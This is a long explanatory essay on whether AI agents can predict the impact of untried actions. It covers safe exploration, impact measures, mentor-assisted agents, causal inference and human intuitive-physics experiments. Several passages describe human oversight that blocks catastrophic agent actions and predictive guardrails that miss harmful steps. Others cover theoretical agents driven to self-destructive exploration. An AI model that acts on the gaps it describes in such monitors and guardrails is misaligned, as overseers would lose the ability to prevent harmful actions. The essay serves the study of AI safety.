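# Human Foresight and the Limits of Machine Prediction: Can an Agent Know the Impact of an Action Without Trying It?

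## The argument that an agent can foresee impact without trying the action

Foresight is predicting what an action will cause before anyone takes it. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. Someone who has never left a pan of oil on a lit stove overnight can still predict that it would probably start a fire, and a guest in an unfamiliar house can usually tell which shelf will not hold a suitcase. Research on AI safety has used this ability to argue that machines could have foresight too. AI agents (systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal) increasingly act on software and physical equipment. Several proposals for keeping them safe assume that an agent can predict the impact of its actions and avoid the harmful ones. Impact means the change an action makes to the world, compared with not taking it. People are the main evidence that such prediction is possible,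 so whether a machine can do it is partly a question about people.

### Learning by trial, and the reply from imagination

A trial is an action that someone takes, at full or reduced scale, partly to learn what it does. Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train agents, consists almost entirely of trials. The system acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually shifts toward actions that scored well. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that a "model-free" learner, meaning one that makes no predictions about where its actions lead, learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or one like it. The usual example is a self-driving car that has to drive off a cliff before it learns to avoid cliffs. Theorists have since proved a theorem about the danger that exploration poses to an agent.

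Saunders and colleagues had a person screen an agent's actions in three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, the overseer watched every frame and blocked any move toward an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic, such as the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. A classifier trained to imitate the overseer's decisions then took over. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. A comparison agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, it kept forgetting to avoid them and had to repeat the mistake to relearn.

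So trying actions was dangerous, and the agents did not reliably learn from it. Human foresight kept the agents safe, but the overseer never had to look far ahead, because Saunders and colleagues picked only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert. They also considered letting the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, but expected this to help only in part. In many tasks, nobody could accurately simulate how people respond to an AI system, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

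In 2022, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that people can imagine courses of action without carrying them out, and so can learn about danger without exposing themselves or anyone else to it. Their method, ReQueST, gives an agent a similar ability. A neural network learns to simulate the environment. People watch videos of hypothetical behaviour in the simulation and give feedback, and a second model learns their judgments. The agent then plans with both models. The approach worked in a 3D environment with feedback from real people.

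The simulator learned from recordings of humans exploring the environment safely. The agent's predictions therefore relied on the experience of people who had already moved through that environment and knew what to avoid.

### Why limits on impact depend on prediction

One family of safety proposals aims to limit how much an agent changes the world, whatever its goal. Proponents hope that "do the task and disturb little else" is easier to specify than the full range of human values. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this work, divides the judgment of impact into three parts. The agent first needs a baseline, which is the world to compare against. Doing nothing can be a bad baseline, though it seems the obvious one, because a car entering a bend will crash if the agent does nothing. The agent also needs a measure of which differences count, and a prediction model, because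 one or both of the worlds it is comparing have not happened.

Almost any act has enormous long-run effects. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. No agent can trace such effects, so Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact should count only predictable ones. This is sensible, but in practice what counts as predictable depends on the agent's own model, so a harm that the model misses adds nothing to the score.

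*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) proposes attainable utility preservation, a measure that researchers still build on. It treats an action as high-impact if it changes what the agent could go on to achieve. Making one paperclip has little impact because it leaves nearly everything else possible, unlike turning the planet into paperclips. To score an action, the agent considers a set of goals it is not pursuing. For each goal, it estimates how well it could do if it took the action now and then pursued that goal, and how well it could do if it did nothing first. It adds up the absolute differences and subtracts a scaled version of the total from its reward. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that suddenly becomes better at many goals has acquired power.

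Suppose the agent could score 10, 6 and 4 on three side goals after doing nothing, and 10, 1 and 6 after taking some action. The scores change by 0, 5 and 2, for a total of 7. In the version that Naiff and Goel describe, the agent divides this total by 20, the sum of the scores available after doing nothing, to get an impact of 0.35.

Every number in that sum is a prediction. Turner counted this as an advantage during training, because the agent avoids an action as soon as it realizes that the consequences are big, without waiting for someone to say that they are bad. This works only if the agent can foresee those consequences. The planning agents in his demonstrations, which solved small grid puzzles such as reaching a goal without breaking a vase, had access to the simulator, which contained the actual rules of their world, so the demonstrations are evidence of how the measure behaves when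 foresight is perfect.

Turner listed as an open question whether an agent with an inaccurate model might still have a high impact. He guessed that this was "not very likely." An agent with a terrible model seemed to him unlikely to achieve anything large unless it started near the means of great impact. That is plausible for an agent that is bad at everything. It is less reassuring for an agent whose model is mostly good but wrong in a few places, because such an agent is competent enough to act on a large scale and can still misjudge a particular step. The exception also matters a good deal, because an agent that holds the passwords to a company's servers starts near the means of great impact.

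Later work depends somewhat less on the model being right from the start. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises Turner's measure to other ways of scoring an action and replaces the fixed penalty strength with one that adjusts while the agent runs. This gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations, but a bound on the rate is much less useful when a single violation would not be survivable.

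### Kelly's objection and the replies to it

Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, had argued against the general idea ten years before Turner's post. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he used the title word for the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem is enough to solve it. He argued that without experiments, prototypes and failures, "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results." In his view, no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and contemplating the existing literature, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He thought simulation would not remove the need for experiments, because somebody has to test each model against the thing it models, and tests on living cells can go no faster than the cells do.

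Kelly was writing about how fast a superhuman AI could make discoveries, not about whether an agent can tell that an action is harmful. Predicting that a car will fall takes no new physics. But the objection does apply to the cases that should worry safety researchers most, where the outcome depends on a mechanism nobody has measured.

The fullest reply, *Think Twice* (2013), argues that the amount of evidence needed for a conclusion depends on who is drawing it. In one study, half the people recognised Napoleon from a portrait of six by seven pixels. Similarly, a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, and it could run them faster, in parallel and on smaller samples. *Think Twice* still grants that physical experiments are necessary to verify models, which was much of Kelly's point. A reader responding to the paper's announcement on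 the forum LessWrong added particle accelerators, the weather and stock-market crashes as areas where intelligence helps least.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be extremely dangerous, similarly argue that thinking faster shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back and one hour spent picking out items. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because picking out items still takes an hour.

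A later round of the debate, about molecular machines, came closer to the central question. The post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* concedes that a new circuit board often works the first time, because engineers already know exactly how each chip behaves. They have no comparable knowledge of parts for nanomachines, and simulating those machines from basic physics takes too much computation. One commenter replied that this kind of reasoning would, in 2008, have ruled out machine prediction of protein structures, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later achieved. Another answered that AlphaFold 2 still makes errors, and that errors compound when a design has to work at the first attempt. For example, if fifty independent steps are each 99% reliable, they all succeed only about 60% of the time.

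Both sides can cite AlphaFold 2 as evidence. It predicts protein structures that nobody has determined, but it learned to do so from a database of proteins that other people had already studied in laboratory experiments.

The best point in the nanobot exchange is that a designer can choose what to build, and so does not have to predict everything. Engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them, partly by making them stronger than necessary, and a protein designer can consider only proteins that fold in especially predictable ways. An agent could likewise prefer actions whose results are easy to foresee. This helps a good deal when a predictable action will do the job, but the agent must be able to tell which of its predictions to trust.

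There is a similar dispute over AI research. Sceptics of a rapid takeoff say that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to know what works. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that thinking can replace computing power in this field more than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not be sufficient for superintelligence. In a passage quoted by the economist Jones, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. This is more useful than asking whether intelligence is enough. For foresight, the answer may vary greatly with the kind of action.

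### The premises, and two versions of the conclusion

The argument from human foresight runs as follows.

1. People foresee the effects of novel actions, meaning actions that they have neither taken nor watched anyone take in similar conditions.
2. They do so with a general model of how the world works.
3. A machine can have a model at least as good.
4. So a machine need not experiment to learn an action's impact.

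Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and much depends on what counts as "similar." A driver who has never gone over a cliff has watched thousands of objects fall. If that counts as having seen the action before, the driver is remembering, and few actions are novel. Otherwise, the driver's correct prediction is real foresight, though an easy kind.

An alternative to Premise 2 is that people may avoid many dangers because someone else tried the action and passed on the result, as with poisonous mushrooms. A machine that has read the same warnings gets the same protection, which is useful but doesn't cover dangers that nobody has encountered yet.

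Of the premises, AI progress most obviously supports premise 3. But a machine could predict the impact of actions as well as people do on average and still do worse on rare harmful actions, and the average would not show this.

The conclusion also does not fully follow from the premises, because people with excellent models still run trials. Drug companies, for example, employ capable chemists but still test new compounds on volunteers. A machine that matched human foresight could therefore skip experiments only where human foresight is good enough for the stakes.

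The conclusion that an agent can foresee impact without trying the action has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, an agent can skip many trials because its model already gives the answer. Hardly anyone in the Kelly debate denies this, and Kelly himself expected AI to speed up science. In the strong version, trials are unnecessary even for novel, high-stakes actions. The replies to Kelly mostly stop short of that, but a limit on impact needs something close to it, because an agent has to score a dangerous action correctly before taking it for the first time. A weaker ability to predict would be enough if the agent declined every action it could not predict, but it would then need to know where its model fails, and each refusal would make it less useful.

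### What evidence would have to show

Evidence for the strong version would have to show that an agent can accurately predict the effects of novel actions, since memory alone could explain a good record on familiar ones. The predictions must also be action-conditional, meaning that they are about what would happen if the agent took a given action. Someone can be very good at forecasting what will happen anyway without knowing what a particular intervention would change.

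The argument would also have to show that the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated predictor gives each of many actions a 20% chance of harm, about a fifth of them turn out to be harmful. Jack Clark's newsletter describes a test of this kind, SciResearch-Eval, in which an AI agent measures a material's thermal properties using a simulator whose physics may be wrong. The agent must report each property as a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. An agent that trusts a bad simulator will give ranges that are too narrow, which the scoring penalises.

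The remaining requirement is risk recall, the share of harmful actions that a predictor flags as harmful. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to assess predictive guardrails, which are safeguards that forecast the effects of an agent's next action and warn or block before the agent takes it. The paper also reports overall accuracy and risk precision, the share of warnings that are correct, because a predictor can have high overall accuracy and still miss many harmful actions.

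Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. A predictor that calls every action safe is 99% accurate, but its risk recall is zero, so it is useless as a safeguard. A second predictor flags 50 actions, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. With 42 false alarms and 2 misses, its accuracy is lower, at 95.6%, but it catches 80% of the harmful actions. Its precision is only 16%, so the agent or its overseer will spend a lot of time on false alarms. A predictor that flagged every action would have perfect recall but would stop all work.

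Calibration can mislead in the same setting. A predictor that gives each of the 1,000 actions a 1% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 1% of them are harmful, but it cannot distinguish the harmful actions from the harmless ones.

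## What formal and philosophical work says about prediction without trial

### Why a guarantee of optimal behaviour is dangerous

An agent that learns only by trial is at risk from its own trials. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a stronger result about asymptotically optimal agents, including those that model the world and plan ahead. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best it could obtain from its current position. A computable environment is roughly any world that a computer program could simulate.

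This standard is lenient because it ignores opportunities the agent has already lost. A car at the bottom of a cliff meets it if nothing the car could do from there would earn more reward. Even so, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself, which would be a huge loss of ability for an agent in the real world. The theorem's one assumption about the actual environment, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever.

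One of the three theorists wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out. The proof shows what would happen to an agent that had to settle such a question.

Suppose the agent has never jumped. Its observations fit the real world, but they also fit an imaginary world that is identical up to the first jump and gives maximal reward forever afterwards. The imaginary world is computable, so the guarantee has to hold there too. An agent that never jumps would violate the guarantee, because it would keep getting less than the maximum reward when one jump would give it the maximum forever. So the agent must jump. If the jump doesn't bring maximal reward, the same reasoning applies to a world where the second jump does, then the third, and so on. The agent must therefore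 keep trying everything for as long as it can. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1%, and its chance of surviving an unlimited number is zero.

This argument applies however well the agent predicts. Even an agent that is almost certain jumping is fatal must try it to meet the guarantee. An agent can benefit from foresight only if it is willing to leave some possibilities untested, and so risk missing something good.

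Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that makes this trade. One of its two buttons always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with 50% confidence that this moment will never come. At the first step, trying the second button has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so a try is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% confident that the button will never give a reward. Another try then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent gives up for good. The agent might be wrong about the button, but giving up seems reasonable given the theorem.

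The behaviour of such an agent depends heavily on the beliefs it starts with. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) discusses AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world and maximises its expected reward. The paper notes that AIXI's initial beliefs may keep it out of traps or lead it into them.

### Asking for help with the unfamiliar

In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online post about the theorem, Cohen concluded that exploration isn't safe, so a trusted person should do it instead. He and his colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that works this way. Most of the time, it does whatever it predicts will earn the most reward. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon, more often when it expects to learn a lot. Since it has only a finite amount to learn, its probability of handing over control falls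 to zero. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

Mentee gives up the guarantee of optimal behaviour. It may outperform its mentor, but it may never discover the best course of action if the mentor never tries it. Its safety is also limited to exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward through a failure of foresight, if it generalised badly from what it had seen. The mentor would not be in control at that point to prevent it.

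Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares dispensed rewards, and others were traps that, once entered, imposed a penalty of 30 on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor had complete knowledge of the only danger that mattered.

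Mentee is an idealised design because it has to weigh up every computable world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) used a simpler rule in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The agent asks for help when its situation is too unlike any that it has already asked about. Each step carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable error, and the agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through every step without one. It never sees these probabilities and learns only what the mentor would do in the situations it asks about.

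The first result was that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. In one example, situations lie along a line divided into many short stretches. Each stretch has its own safe action, which gives no clue to the safe action in the next. An agent that seldom asks will never have asked about most stretches, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long enough run catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

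The positive result needs two main assumptions. The first, "local generalization", is that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably also safe in a similar one. Formally, the extra risk from reusing the mentor's advice is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough that an agent could learn the policy if mistakes were harmless. Under these assumptions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help.

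That agent only had to avoid catastrophe, which an agent can often do while achieving very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some changes are permanent. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent can't tell which is which.

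The 2025 result has severe limits. The agent must be able to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and so always know when it is somewhere unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem. The agent must also observe the whole state of its world. And it may need to ask very often, because the bound on the number of questions grows with the number of steps raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for ten dimensions and a million steps is about 530,000 questions. An initial set of recorded examples could reduce this considerably.

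Similarity is also hard to define. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped just above 3 mm, a measure of similarity based only on the difference in size would wrongly treat the two spots as alike. So the agent needs to know which differences matter before it can tell whether an action is new in an important way.

An agent without a mentor might decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies this option for an agent that can always abstain without loss, while acting could cause unlimited loss. The paper includes two negative results about the tension between exploration and safety. Its assumption about abstaining is convenient, but it does not hold for a surgeon halfway through an operation.

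### Why people survive with so little exploration

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has offered a several-part explanation of why people are not constantly destroyed by their curiosity.

The first explanation is that the world is regular. Simple hypotheses tend to be true, so someone who prefers them will make many correct predictions about untried actions. For example, no plausible mechanism links jumping off a roof to eternal bliss, so a sensible person gives the idea almost no weight. But people sometimes need to experiment, so Kosoy does not think regularity can be the full explanation.

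People also start with useful instincts. Evolution has probably given them some grasp of three-dimensional space and how objects in it push one another around. They learn from others how to explore safely. Parents tell a child that a hot stove is dangerous, and adults can draw on the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation. Kosoy compares this guidance to the role of an advisor in her formal work.

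In Kosoy's design, as Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has already seen a mentor take it there. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent can still achieve the best possible long-run reward without ever taking a novel action, provided that the mentor acts safely and sometimes chooses the best action.

Kosoy saw that teaching only moves the problem, because somebody first had to find out about the stove. If we treat humanity as a single agent, it has carried out an enormous number of trials, many of them fatal to the individuals involved. Humanity survived because, at least for most of history, it was hard for any one person to damage all of it irreparably. Instincts also come from a long series of trials, and evolution could continue through countless failures because it is hard to produce a species that wipes out all life.

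Much human foresight rests on trials made by someone else, so an individual's foresight is weaker evidence that trials are unnecessary. This reliance also makes the past a poor guide to actions that could do irreparable damage to everyone, because there may be no earlier trial to learn from and no survivors to pass on the result.

Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough for mistakes to be recoverable: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. On this account, people learn by trial, but someone else selects the trials. This requires a parent who already knows the dangers. A mentored machine depends on its mentor in the same way, which is a weakness if it enters situations that no mentor understands.

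### Why watching is not enough

Other people's experience helps predict an action's effects only if it shows what the action caused, and records of what happened often don't show this. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) mentions that students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but this does not mean that struggling students should work less.

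In a hypothetical group of 200 students, half choose to spend less than two hours a week on their problem sets, and 80% of them get high grades. The other half spend longer, and 40% of them get high grades. Their teacher is considering a two-hour limit for everyone. In one model, long hours exhaust students and lower their grades. In another, more able students both finish faster and get higher grades because of their ability, and the hours themselves have no effect on grades.

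| Model | High grades among students who choose short hours | High grades among students who choose long hours | High grades if the teacher limits everyone to two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours lower grades | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Ability determines both | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The two models fit the data equally well. The first predicts that the limit will raise the number of high grades from 120 to 160, and the second predicts no change. A third model, in which slower students need the extra time, would also fit the data and predict that the limit does harm. Records of two million students would not help the teacher choose among them, since the models make the same predictions about everything the teacher could see without intervening.

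Statisticians write the two quantities differently. P(high grade | short hours) is the share of high grades among students who happen to work short hours. P(high grade | do(short hours)) is the share that would result from making students work short hours. An action-conditional prediction requires the second.

Lange and Kording explain that choosing between causal models takes either background knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of an intervention. The teacher could try the limit on a randomly chosen group, which would be a trial, or rely on what she already knows about practice and learning. People often manage without a trial in this second way, by transferring causal knowledge between things with similar properties. For example, someone who has handled cups knows roughly what will happen to a dropped bowl. They may never have dropped a bowl, but their causal knowledge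 probably came from somebody's actions on other objects.

### What a capable agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have a model of the world that includes what its actions do. The theorem applies to agents that can achieve many different goals, including long sequences of subgoals. Anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out, approximately, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, even if the agent's designers never gave it an explicit model.

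The proof uses forced choices. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. We let the agent choose between two goals for 100 presses, having the door open at most 30 times or having it open more than 30 times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice indicates whether the expected number of openings is above or below 30. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows down the probability.

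The error in the estimate is at most √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))), where P is the true probability, n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Suppose an agent can handle 101 subgoals and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If an outcome follows an action half the time, the agent's estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points. If the outcome follows one time in a thousand, the maximum error is about half a percentage point, nearly five times the true probability. The agent could treat this outcome as impossible and still satisfy the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions, but those may be the ones that matter for predicting harm.

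The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible harm. It covers a fixed set of actions and assumes that the agent is competent. It shows that an agent able to use an action reliably for many purposes must know roughly what the action does, but not how the agent came to know this or whether it would correctly predict the effect of a new kind of action. In the accompanying experiments, which used an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents learned from records of random behaviour, so their knowledge came from trials.

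Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about its next step does not need a world model, so competent behaviour over short stretches may not indicate foresight. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state of their world. The extended theorem still requires that every state can be reached again.

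### Whether imagining something can justify a prediction

Even an agent with a good model has to use it to form a belief about a particular action. People often do this by imagining the action. Philosophers disagree about whether imagining can justify the resulting belief or merely produce it.

In *The Epistemic Status of the Imagination*, Myers describes a passenger who wonders whether her luggage will fit into the overhead compartment. She imagines trying to fit it in and forms a belief on that basis. Myers thinks that the imagining justifies her belief, and that an imagining can itself be justified or unjustified. A passenger who imagined her suitcase shrinking would not learn whether the real one fits.

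Amy Kind defends imagination using the cases of Nikola Tesla, who reported designing and running machines in his head, and Temple Grandin, who tests her designs for livestock-handling equipment in her imagination first. Kind argues that their imaginings both suggested ideas and gave them reason to believe the designs would work. She thinks an imagining can be informative if it is constrained, meaning that it starts from how the world is and changes only what the imagined situation requires. Tesla and Grandin were exceptional visualisers with long experience of real machines and real cattle, so their cases are better evidence of what imagination can do at its best than of how reliable it usually is.

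Timothy Williamson takes a similar view of conditional beliefs. In his best-known example, someone on a mountainside sees a rock slide into a bush and wonders where it would have gone if the bush hadn't been there. By picturing the slope without the bush, the observer can learn that the rock would have ended up in the lake. A belief about what would happen if someone took an untried action has the same form, except that it concerns the future.

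The main critic here is Jonathan Egeland, who replies to Kind in *Imagination Cannot Justify Empirical Belief* that imagination does not provide the right sort of information to justify beliefs about what the world is actually like. He draws on the difference between having good grounds for a belief and holding the belief because of those grounds, which he thinks Kind neglects. He continues the criticism in *Imagination Cannot Generate Empirical Justification or Knowledge* (2024). If he is right, imagining cannot give the passenger's belief about her luggage new empirical support. Any support has to come from elsewhere, such as having seen the suitcase and similar compartments.

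The two sides may be closer on foresight than the titles suggest. Egeland describes a standard view on which imagination can justify beliefs about what is possible, and perhaps about what would happen if things were different. But whether a particular suitcase would fit depends on facts about the actual suitcase, so predictions about actions involve both what would happen and how things actually are.

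Some defenders argue that imagination draws on stored information that a person cannot use in any other way. A passenger who cannot state the dimensions of her suitcase may still be able to picture turning it sideways. If so, imagining does more than repeat what she already believed. This seems plausible, and it would explain why running a model forward can be worthwhile even though it adds no observations. But imagination does not supply information about a mechanism the person has never encountered in any form. That limit matters more to the safety argument than whether we say imagination creates justification or passes it on.

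### How small errors compound

Errors compound over a chain of predictions, such as the steps of a nanomachine design. If a predictor is right about each step 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 20 steps in a row right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To get all 20 right 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each step, or wrong about once in 390 steps.

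Treating errors as independent is a simplification that can make the estimate too low or too high. If errors come from one shared flaw in the model, they will tend to occur together, and the predictor will get entire chains right more than 36% of the time. If every later prediction builds on an early mistake, accuracy will fall with each step and the result will be worse. Plaut and colleagues avoid the assumption by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened so far. The product is exactly the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

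An agent can often avoid the problem by looking at the result of each step before predicting the next. It then needs to be right about only one step at a time, but every step becomes partly a trial, and this doesn't help when the first mistake is irreversible.

An agent can also avoid the problem by predicting the outcome without predicting everything that leads to it. Lange and Kording contrast two accounts of a broken vase. One describes stress and cracks spreading through countless molecules, and the other is that the cat knocked it off the shelf. Someone who sees the cat approaching the vase can foresee the breakage using a model with very few steps, although nobody could predict where each fragment will land.

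## Experiments on how people predict physical events

Someone who foresees a broken vase without tracking its fragments is using a rough model of a physical event, and experiments suggest that people do this routinely. Physical events are convenient for studying foresight because researchers can compute what would really happen and compare it with what people predicted. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, point out that many predictions about other people have no such correct answer to compare against. Physical events are also a fairly easy case for human foresight, since everyone has handled objects since infancy.

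### The intuitive physics engine

In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain builds working models of the world and runs them to predict what would happen, much as an engineer tests a bridge design before construction. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, turned this idea into a computer program that makes specific predictions about human judgments. They called the proposed mental system an intuitive physics engine, after the software that makes objects fall and collide believably in video games.

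Suppose someone looks at a stack of dishes and wonders whether it will fall. On this account, the prediction has four steps.

1. The person forms a rough three-dimensional model of the scene, which includes the position and approximate shape of each dish, along with properties such as weight and friction.
2. Nobody can see exactly where each dish is or know whether a draught or a bump is coming. So the mind produces several versions of the scene, with slightly different positions and small random pushes.
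3. Each version runs forward in short steps of time. At every step, simple rules for gravity, friction and collisions give the next position of each dish.
4. The person reads the answer off the results. If the dishes fall in seven runs out of ten, the person is about 70% confident that they will fall.

The engine trades precision for speed. Smith and colleagues suggest that it uses the same kinds of shortcuts as game software, such as treating an ornate vase as a plain box when predicting what the vase will hit. These shortcuts save effort but can cause systematic errors.

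A person can also change the imagined scene before simulating it. In an example from Battaglia and colleagues, most people can tell that adding a cast-iron skillet to the stack of dishes would be riskier than adding a paper plate. This is an action-conditional prediction, and the person may never have seen anyone do this.

### The block-tower experiments

Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers, each made of ten randomly stacked blocks. Participants rated how likely each tower was to fall on a scale from 1 to 7, then saw what happened to it in an accurate simulation. They judged every tower six times. The researchers' program rated the towers by running many simulations and averaging the proportion of blocks that fell. In these simulations, it typically shifted the blocks by about a fifth of a block's shorter side and added forces no stronger than a light tap.

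The program's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the amount of uncertainty that best fit people's ratings. But they kept the same settings for later tasks wherever they could, and the program still matched people well.

People correctly judged whether a tower would fall only 66% of the time, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the true outcomes. The program matched people partly because it made the same mistakes. For example, both rated one delicately balanced tower among the most likely to fall, although it would have stayed up. That mistake is reasonable for anyone who can't see the blocks' exact positions, because nearly every tower that looks like this one would fall. Battaglia and colleagues expect people to do better in everyday scenes,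 where most things are clearly stable or clearly unstable.

Participants did not improve with practice. Another ten people who never saw the outcomes gave almost the same ratings, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. So people already had this ability before the experiment.

The researchers then varied the task, each time comparing the full program with a version that ignored something people should take into account.

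| Task | Correlation of the full program with people | Correlation of the reduced version with people | What the reduced version ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | Uncertainty |
| In which direction will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 | Uncertainty |
| Will a tower of heavy and light blocks fall? | 0.80 | 0.63 | Differences in weight |
| In which direction will a tower of heavy and light blocks fall? | 0.78 | 0.41 | Differences in weight |
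| Which colour of block will mostly fall off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 | Obstacles on the table |
| The same, with an arrow showing the direction of the bump | 0.86 | 0.64 | Obstacles on the table |

The bumped table is the closest of these tasks to predicting the effect of an action. Ten people imagined a bump hard enough to knock at least one block onto the floor, and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall. They seem to have taken the obstacles into account. The evidence that they used the direction of the bump is weaker, because a version of the program that ignored direction did almost as well as the full one (0.82 against 0.86). The bump was also not entirely new to participants, who had seen its effects in ten practice trials and saw them again after every fifth trial.

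*A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) compared a simulation program with people, using 1,000 pictures of four-block towers, half of them stable. Without added uncertainty, the program was correct on 94% of them. As the researchers added uncertainty, its answers became less accurate but more like people's. At the setting they chose as the best match, the program was right 70% of the time, compared with 65.5% for people.

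People correctly judged 93% of the unstable towers but only 38% of the stable ones. If we treat a fall as the harm to avoid, their risk recall was 93%, which is good, and about 60% of their warnings were correct. But half the towers were unstable, and if only one in 100 had been unstable, the same error rates would have made more than 98% of the warnings false.

These errors are on the side of caution because few arrangements of blocks balance. Someone who slightly misjudges a block's position can easily imagine a balanced tower falling, but will seldom imagine an unbalanced one standing. The same uncertainty could lead people to miss a danger when only a narrow range of conditions causes harm. If a rolling ball is going to just clip a wine glass, for example, most of the slightly different paths a person imagines may miss the glass, so the ball will seem safe.

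### What a few simulations can miss

The program in the tower experiments ran many simulations per judgment, but people probably run far fewer. Averaging more runs makes answers steadier, so Battaglia and colleagues estimated the number of runs from how much a person's answers varied when the same tower was shown again. They found that three to seven runs per judgment would explain the variation. That many runs were enough to approximate the program's predictions well in these tasks.

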